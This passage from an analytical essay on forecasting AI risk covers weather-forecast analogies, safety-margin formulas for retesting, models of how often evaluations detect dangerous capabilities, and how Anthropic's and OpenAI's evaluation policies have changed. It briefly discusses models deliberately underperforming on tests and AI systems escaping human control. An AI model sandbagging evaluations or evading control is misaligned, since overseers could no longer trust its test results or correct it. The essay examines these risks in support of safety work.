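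A forecaster who knows only minor AI-assisted attacks is much like the model that had seen only weak storms. Sun and colleagues found that this model did as well as the others on ordinary weather and weak hurricanes, so its usual scores did not reveal the failure. Large epidemics and cyberattacks that happened without AI could be equivalent to storms in another ocean, but only if AI-assisted ones would develop similarly.

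### Record-breaking weather

Sun and colleagues tested one AI model on one kind of storm. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared several models on a much larger set of extremes in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (*Science Advances*, April 2026). They collected every local record for heat, cold and wind in 2018 and 2020, counting a record whenever a place went beyond its previous extreme for that calendar month. This gave 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone.

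Most of the AI models beat the European Centre's physics-based model on temperature overall, and all of them beat it on wind. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, the physics-based model was more accurate at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors were larger when the weather broke a record by a wider margin. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues concluded that the AI models had a structural problem with extrapolation.

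Two studies in October disputed this. The April study had tested models that give a single answer. Developers train most such models to minimise their average squared error, which teaches them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the forecast average for tomorrow is 38°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. A model that reports only the average would predict 38°C, even if it had correctly learned that there is a 16% chance of a record. The physics-based model instead produces one possible course of the weather, which will sometimes be extreme.

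Wessel and colleagues therefore compared AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. Three days ahead, two newer AI systems scored 21% and 24% better than the Centre's ensemble at predicting whether a heat record would be broken. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) found that four AI systems beat the same ensemble on heat and cold records at every lead time from two to ten days. The AI systems' advantage on heat records fell from 18–34% at two days to 2–10% at ten. The results for wind were mixed, and one small AI system was clearly worse than the physics-based ensemble.

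The reversal also appears with the older models. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) took the three main AI models from the April study and the physics-based model, and turned each single forecast into a range of outcomes. It fitted and scored these ranges on the same weather, so the comparison measures how much information each model's forecasts contained, and a forecaster at the time might not have done as well. On that measure, the AI models were the most informative about extremes in most settings. According to Physics World, the April study's team is now testing newer AI models that give probabilities.

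Someone who read only the April study might have avoided all AI forecasts for heat warnings, although it tested only a few models that each gave one answer. People overgeneralize in the same way when they treat a finding about one language model as a finding about AI.

The newer results also have limits. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' data, only 28 readings exceeded the old heat record by more than two standard deviations of that month's usual extremes. On those, at a lead time of two days, the AI system WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble. Its overall score at the same threshold was 61% better, mostly because it gave less weight to extreme heat on the many occasions when none occurred. Correctly ruling out disasters is useful, but it is a different skill from predicting them. Similarly, a forecaster who gives AI catastrophes a very low probability every year will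 have an excellent score until one happens.

These studies are consistent with the hurricane experiment. A heat record in one town may be ordinary weather somewhere else, so training data from the whole world can include something like it. The model trained without strong hurricanes had no comparable storms in its data from anywhere.

### Changing methods and few results

The laws of physics are the same during a record heatwave as on any other day, so a physics-based model has no special difficulty forecasting one. AI development has no comparable laws. When developers change their training methods, a relationship that held for several generations of models can stop holding. Some predictions failed this way when reasoning models arrived.

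Meteorologists also find out quickly when they are wrong. A weather service that issues a ten-day forecast every day gets 365 results a year, though neighbouring days often have similar weather. Someone who forecasts AI six months ahead can get only two results a year from periods that don't overlap. Collecting 20 would take ten years, and by then most would be about models built by outdated methods. Forecasting many benchmarks at once gives more results, but one surprising model may affect them all.

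Meteorologists can also produce extra data. In *Long-Range Distillation*, Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025) trained a model to forecast several weeks ahead. Because 40 years of records contain too few independent examples, they first trained it on more than 10,000 years of weather simulated by another AI model. After further training on real weather, it was about as good as the European Centre's ensemble at this range. Nobody has a simulator of AI development that would justify the same approach.

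Even with plentiful data, it can be unclear which weather model is best. When Van Velthoven and colleagues rechecked older AI weather models, the ranking for temperature depended on which of two standard reconstructions of past weather they used as the truth. The problem is more serious for people forecasting AI risks, because a saturated test may not show how good the newest model is.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

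A hurricane forecast can change the number of deaths, since people can leave, but it doesn't affect the storm. With AI, a published forecast can change both the technology and the harm.

A forecast of capability may help cause the progress it predicts. The usual example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular rate. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, note that the law predicted the semiconductor industry's progress so well that the industry adopted it in its official plans, which made the trend a target as well. An AI company that expects its rivals' models to improve at a certain pace has a similar reason to keep up.

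Forecasts of harm are more often self-defeating. Suppose the chance of a serious incident is 30% without expensive safeguards and 5% with them, and the developer adds them only if the published forecast is 20% or more. Any forecast of 20% or more would lower the true chance to 5%, and any lower forecast would leave it at 30%, so no published forecast could be correct.

The difficulty comes from the sudden response at 20%. In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader pointed out that an accurate forecast must exist if people's behaviour changes by less than the forecast does, but doubted that people are so steady. AI companies' safety rules often add safeguards at a fixed threshold, so a sudden response is realistic. The forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing two numbers, 30% without the safeguards and 5% with them. But only one situation will happen, so nobody can check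 the other number. If the developer adds the safeguards and nothing goes wrong, critics can say that the 30% warning was exaggerated.

### Weather and climate

July in Paris will almost certainly be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. Climate forecasts are about averages over a long period. These averages depend on slower influences, such as sunlight and greenhouse gases, so the two-week limit on weather forecasts doesn't apply to them.

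Seasonal forecasts fall in between. Martin and colleagues explain that beyond a few weeks, the atmosphere's starting state becomes less useful, and forecasting skill comes from slow patterns such as El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. Forecasters at this range have to give probabilities, and they usually predict averages, such as a week's mean temperature.

A capability trend is more like climate, because it combines the work of many researchers and companies. Whether one company's next model can break into a certain kind of network is more like weather. OpenAI correctly predicted in 2025 that cyber capability would keep rising, but AISI didn't foresee how soon a model would take over Zero Energy. People who trust extrapolation and people who don't disagree partly because they have different questions in mind.

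People who plan against severe harms need to forecast both the general level of AI capability and the abilities of particular models. A government deciding whether to stockpile protective equipment for the next ten years can work from the general level, and it doesn't much matter which month a new ability appears. A company deciding whether to release a model in March has to know what that model can do.

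The comparison with climate makes AI forecasting look better founded than it is. Climate scientists understand why greenhouse gases warm the planet, so they have reasons to expect a trend to continue or change. A line fitted to benchmark scores doesn't explain why the scores follow that trend. Climate scientists can't predict how much fuel people will burn, so they publish separate projections for different levels of emissions. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly asked its panel about both slow and rapid AI progress.

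### How far ahead anyone can see

The best-known estimate of the limit for world politics comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' predictions for about two decades. Tetlock and Gardner (2015) wrote in *Superforecasting* that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they predicted about five years ahead. They attributed such limits to the same sensitivity to small events that Lorenz had found in the weather.

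Some technology forecasts have held for much longer, as Moore's law did for decades. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also cite a forecast in the 1995 edition of Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook. Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a computer would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues judged that most earlier attempts to forecast AI had not gone well, perhaps because they concerned vague goals such as human-level intelligence instead of a definite measure such as a chess rating.

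Tetlock's limit and Moore's law are compatible. Tetlock asked mostly about events that a few people's decisions could change, while the number of transistors on a chip depends on thousands of small improvements. Moore's law is also a selected example, since people remember it because it lasted and have forgotten many trends that didn't. Forecasting the technology is also only part of forecasting harm. Someone who extended Moore's law from 1975 to 2000 could have been roughly right about chips without foreseeing email viruses.

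Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject the use of extinction probabilities in policy, believe that the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of how accurately geopolitical events can be predicted. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better at forecasting events such as elections than trained people, particularly teams with simple software. They attribute most of the remaining error to chance, which more intelligence cannot remove.

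Scott Alexander discussed this prediction in the summer of 2026 in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but had found no decisive argument against them on this prediction. He estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31 on the forecasting site Metaculus in July, against 36 for top professional forecasters. In the most recent Metaculus tournament, people had taken the first two places and an AI system had come third. AI systems were gaining about 0.9 points a month, and at that rate they would catch up with the top professionals in about six months.

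If AI forecasters reach the level of the best people and then stop improving, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about where the limit lies, but the limit is further away if they keep improving. Alexander expected a good indication of which it is within a year and a decisive answer within two.

One reader objected that chaos limits AI systems as much as people, however intelligent the systems are. Alexander replied that we can't predict the weather six months ahead, but forecasts for six days ahead are much better than they were in 1990, and forecasters can say months in advance whether a strong El Niño is likely. He accepted that a limit exists but saw no way to tell whether it is close to today's best performance or far beyond it. Meteorologists can estimate this distance for the weather by running a model from two nearly identical states and watching the results diverge, but no one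 can do that for world politics or AI development.

The test would also leave out the questions that matter most for severe risk. Forecasters build their records on questions with clear answers within months, such as who will win an election. Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, with technical checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose allies were working towards such a treaty, did not accept these figures, and suggested that the question was too different from those the systems were known to forecast well. A catastrophe caused with a model that nobody has built yet is just as unfamiliar, so even beating every human at forecasting elections would be little evidence that an AI system could forecast such a catastrophe.

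## Safety margins, retesting and other ways to act on ageing evidence

A developer that can't predict its next model can still leave a safety margin by requiring today's model to fall well short of the danger threshold. It can then test again before later models could reach that threshold.

### How large a margin has to be

Suppose a developer tests its best model every T months and needs L months to get a result. After today's test, the next result arrives in T + L months, and until then the developer has to rely on what it measured today. If ability doubles every d months, it will have grown by a factor of 2^((T+L)/d) in that time. The danger threshold must therefore be at least that many times the ability measured today:

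margin ≥ 2^((T + L)/d)

Here are the margins for some combinations of interval and delay:

| Months between tests | Months to get a result | Margin if doubling takes 7 months | Margin if doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 1 | 3.6 | 12 |

If a company tests every six months, waits a month for the result, and worries about any model with a time horizon of 16 hours or more, it could accept a model with a time horizon of up to eight hours at the slower pace, but only about four hours at the faster pace. Cutting a month from the wait for results (L) helps exactly as much as cutting a month from the interval between tests (T), because only their sum matters.

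These are minimum margins. If the company needs three more months to put safeguards in place after a bad result, the exponent must include those months too, and the 3.8 in the table becomes almost 7. If the testers may also have missed half of the model's ability, the margin doubles to nearly 14.

The company also has to know the doubling time, d. If progress becomes twice as fast, d halves and the required margin is squared, so a twofold margin has to become fourfold. METR estimates that Anthropic's models recently improved about twice as fast as before, so anyone still using an older doubling time could set too small a margin.

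A margin large enough for steady growth can be too small for a sudden jump. A model that arrives s months ahead of the trend uses up as much of the margin as s extra months of growth, so the exponent becomes (T + L + s)/d. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on cybersecurity tests. To allow for a jump that size, a company that tests every six months with a one-month delay would need a fourfold margin at the slower pace of growth and an almost 15-fold margin at the faster pace. Even that may not be enough, because no record of past jumps can rule out a larger one.

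Testing each new model before its release works better against jumps in capability. OpenAI needed only a few days of results to see that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it did not have to predict the size of the improvement. But a test before release comes too late for people outside the company who planned their defences around the previous model, and it doesn't protect against a model that is dangerous while still in training.

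### When the tests have gaps

The margin formula assumes that a test will detect when a model has crossed the threshold. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) calculates how likely detection is when tests cover some levels of danger better than others.

They place danger on a single scale, in this case from 0 to 10. Each part of the scale has a test sensitivity, which is the rate at which tests detect danger of that level in a model that has reached it. Tests for levels that the model hasn't reached always come back negative. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high. If R is the sensitivity added up from the danger threshold to the model's true level, the chance that the tests have detected the crossing is:

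P = 1 − e^(−R)

In the simplest case, sensitivity is the same everywhere, and R is the sensitivity multiplied by how far the model is past the threshold. The table applies this formula with a threshold of 5 and a sensitivity of 2 per point for strong tests and 0.5 for weak ones. These sensitivities reproduce the paper's results.

| Model's true level | Strong tests | Weak tests | Strong tests, but none between 5 and 6 | Weak tests, falling to 0.1 above 6 |
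|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86% | 39% | 0% | 39% |
| 7 | 98% | 63% | 86% | 45% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 78% | 98% | 50% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 92% | Over 99.9% | 59% |

A gap in the tests just above the threshold delays discovery of a crossing by as long as models take to get past the gap. If the danger level rises by one point a year, even the strong tests in the fourth column find nothing for a year after the crossing. They catch up quickly afterwards, but by then the company may have released the model. When tests become sparse at higher levels, as in the last column, evaluators may never discover the crossing. Weak tests that continue up to level 10 miss it 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those that become sparse above level 6.

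Bova and colleagues also simulated a developer that pays for good tests at first, then cuts back under pressure from competitors. Its estimates become more accurate for a while because it already has tests for the next few levels. Once models advance beyond those tests, the estimates become far too low just after the threshold. The developer's earlier accuracy would make these low estimates more convincing.

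If evaluators spent the whole budget on tests above the threshold, they would see no sign of models approaching it and would have little time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near current models' level and tests of more severe dangers. AISI had a test of the second kind, Zero Energy. It was too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol, so AISI could use it to measure Astra's improvement.

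The model also explains why repeating a test may add little. Bova and colleagues assume that if a test misses a danger in one AI model, it will miss it in the next, so rerunning the same tests gives new information only about levels that AI models have just reached. A developer that tests twice as often without writing harder tests may learn almost nothing more.

Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, and they could not work out how sensitive real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research were. They also acknowledge that some of their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real dangers don't lie on one scale, and real tests sometimes raise false alarms. So a company can't use the model to estimate how likely it is to miss a crossing, but the model does show where a missing test would do the most damage.

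### How Anthropic's retesting rules changed

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test a model every time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in methods. As a safety margin, the company aimed for tests that would trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute it was worried about.

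The two numbers fit together as T and L do in the formula. A model that had just passed its tests could grow fourfold before the next round, and another 50% during testing, without exceeding the sixfold margin. Anthropic also promised tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

In October 2024, after 13 months, Anthropic replaced the sixfold margin with a requirement to make informal estimates of how further work would improve a model's results. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluations was too immature for confident predictions about the right margin. On its web page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had never explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and had used observations and rough predictions instead. The company thought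 this posed minimal risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need numerical predictions later.

At the same time, Anthropic extended the time limit from three months to six. One round of tests had finished three days late, and the company found that a three-month schedule made its teams rush. Slower and more thorough testing reduces the chance of missing an ability but requires a larger margin. With a one-month delay and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the minimum margin rises from 2.2 to 3.8.

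Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the six-month limit and called for a quick preliminary check first. A full assessment followed if effective compute had grown fourfold in areas relevant to the risks, or if there had been six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Ideally, the full assessment would finish within about a month, which matches the example of T = 6 and L = 1. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

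Since July 8, 2026, Anthropic has worked under version 3.4, which relies on Risk Reports published every three to six months. These reports cover the company's public models and the riskiest of those it uses internally. Each report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. The latest report may therefore be about seven months out of date by the time the next one appears.

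Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an extra analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Several small improvements should eventually trigger a new analysis, because each model is compared with those already covered. But Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and the policy sets no numerical threshold.

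In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the February 2026 version that introduced the reports, the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomed them. It thought they would make Anthropic more transparent, but would still depend largely on what the company reports about itself. GovAI also preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep in practice. That is a reasonable defence of dropping a sixfold margin that nobody knew how to measure, although it leaves outsiders without a number to check.

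A margin also needs a fixed threshold, and Anthropic has had trouble defining the one for automated AI research. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if progress is twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. For this second test, automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. The company revised this definition in April and again in July. In the same week in November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold, and Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that it already had.

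### How OpenAI allows for uncertainty

OpenAI (2026) still calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The framework combines automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases and occasional deeper studies that check whether those tests still work. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how OpenAI meets its legal obligations, including a California law on advanced AI and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

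Under the second document, OpenAI applies "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk, but it does not specify their size. For example, it may treat a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule this out, even without direct evidence. This protects against uncertainty about the tested model, but it does not establish how far below the threshold a model must be for the result to remain useful for six months.

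OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives two options for models that might deliberately do badly on tests. OpenAI can find a way of testing that overcomes the deception, or it can assume a cautious upper limit for what the model would have scored if it had tried. The second option adds a safety margin for hidden ability, though choosing the upper limit may be as hard as finding the ability.

OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that justification. This could make outdated assessments easier to notice. For example, if a company approved a model because the model couldn't carry out long attacks alone, the company could list a new scaffold that enables such attacks as a reason to reopen the decision.

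### METR's review of a risk report

One section of Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026, argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. METR, an outside organisation, reviewed the section along with unpublished material from Anthropic and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim.

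METR thought the survey was of little use for judging the overall level of risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that matters more in a small sample.

The argument also focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR asked Anthropic to improve the survey and to report other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

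METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field.

Evidence about an unchanged model can become stronger as more people use it and nothing goes wrong, but that doesn't make the evidence a better guide to the model's successors. In November 2026, METR concluded that AI was probably most of the reason Anthropic's models were still improving at the faster pace. A report that followed the speed of research more closely might have been more useful for anticipating what came next, though Anthropic had not been wrong about Opus 4.6.

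METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it first received it and one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make in the public version, though perhaps not in the same words. When a developer usefully revises its argument after criticism, publishing both reviews lets readers see how weak the first argument was, which they would not learn from the revised report alone.

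### Expiry dates and quick tests

An expiry date on an assessment makes the age of its evidence hard to ignore. Companies can set one with the margin formula. If growth is steady, a model with a margin of M stays below the threshold for d × log₂(M) months, where d is the doubling time in months. A fourfold margin lasts 14 months if doubling takes seven months, and about seven months if it takes 3.6. The assessment has to expire earlier if the company needs time to retest and install safeguards.

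A sensible rule would end an assessment on its expiry date or when a listed event happens, whichever comes first. An expiry date alone isn't enough, because a much stronger model could arrive the day after the assessment. Anthropic's current policy comes close to this rule by combining regular reports with extra ones for significantly more capable models, though an old report doesn't formally lapse.

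An assessment's expiry date is only a reminder if the company can carry on as before once it passes. Anthropic's 2025 rule offered a stricter default, because a company that has to treat a model as dangerous until it has shown otherwise has a reason to finish its tests on time. But the company may also have to delay a harmless model, or pay for safeguards the model doesn't need, because it has run out of time or good tests.

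Quick tests are a cheaper way to shorten the interval. If a company runs one every month and follows any warning with a month-long full assessment, the formula requires a margin of only 1.5 at the faster pace, compared with 3.8 for a full assessment every six months. This assumes the quick test works. If it detects a dangerous model 70% of the time and its misses are independent, the chance of missing the danger three months in a row is under 3%. But if the test consists of written questions and the danger comes from the model's ability to carry out long tasks, it may miss the danger every time.

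The company can set the alarm at a low score to reduce misses, but this causes more false alarms. With a 10% chance of a false alarm each month, it would run about one unnecessary full assessment a year, which a large company can easily afford. It should also run some full assessments when the quick test finds nothing, because otherwise it would never discover that the test had stopped working. OpenAI's occasional deeper studies serve this purpose.

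### Preparing for harm without forecasting it

Margins, expiry dates and quick tests all depend on estimates of how fast ability is growing and where the danger begins. A society can also protect itself in ways that stay useful when new models come out. Hospitals can keep protective equipment such as masks, software companies can fix flaws faster, and power companies can practise restoring electricity after an attack.

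In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor call for policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Better monitoring for new diseases is one example, because natural epidemics will happen whether or not AI ever helps a terrorist. They also ask governments to become better at responding to new evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't reject all forecasting. They think milestones, such as results on particular tests or effects on the economy, are easier to predict because forecasters can build up a record on such questions. They warn that test scores are a poor guide to real-world effects, and would prefer direct forecasts of quantities such as military spending on AI. A government could use these forecasts to decide which defences to strengthen first without estimating the probability of human extinction.

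Some harms may leave no time to respond. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focuses on harms that people would feel immediately or could not undo. OpenAI expects that a new, highly dangerous kind of engineered germ could kill millions of people and that society would have few defences against it. If a model could help an expert create one, OpenAI's rule is to stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and also to contribute to preparations for a pandemic.

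AI that speeds up its own development could also change faster than people can gather evidence about it. In the same framework, one sign that self-improvement has reached the Critical level is a generation's worth of progress in about four weeks, sustained for several months. At that pace, a company that published a risk report every six months would go through about six generations between reports. A government that waited for evidence before acting would be even further behind.

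Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. But they argue that governments have to choose among possible dangers and can't treat each one as urgent merely because waiting could be fatal, since that reasoning would also require governments to prepare for an alien invasion. They add that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk, but leave the argument for a later essay.

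The comparison with aliens is weaker for cyberattacks and epidemics than for extinction, because both have happened and there is measured evidence of what AI can contribute to cyberattacks. For these harms, the difficulty about time is mostly a reason not to wait and see, since equipment bought before an epidemic is ready when it starts. A government still has to start early enough. If a new vaccine factory takes three years to build, the decision to build it depends on a rough forecast of the threat in three years, but not on knowing which model will exist by then.

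Resilience offers much less protection against an AI system that escapes human control and can work around the defences people have prepared. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of this well enough to justify restrictions. A developer must still decide whether to train such a system, and resilience measures such as masks and software updates do not make that decision easier.
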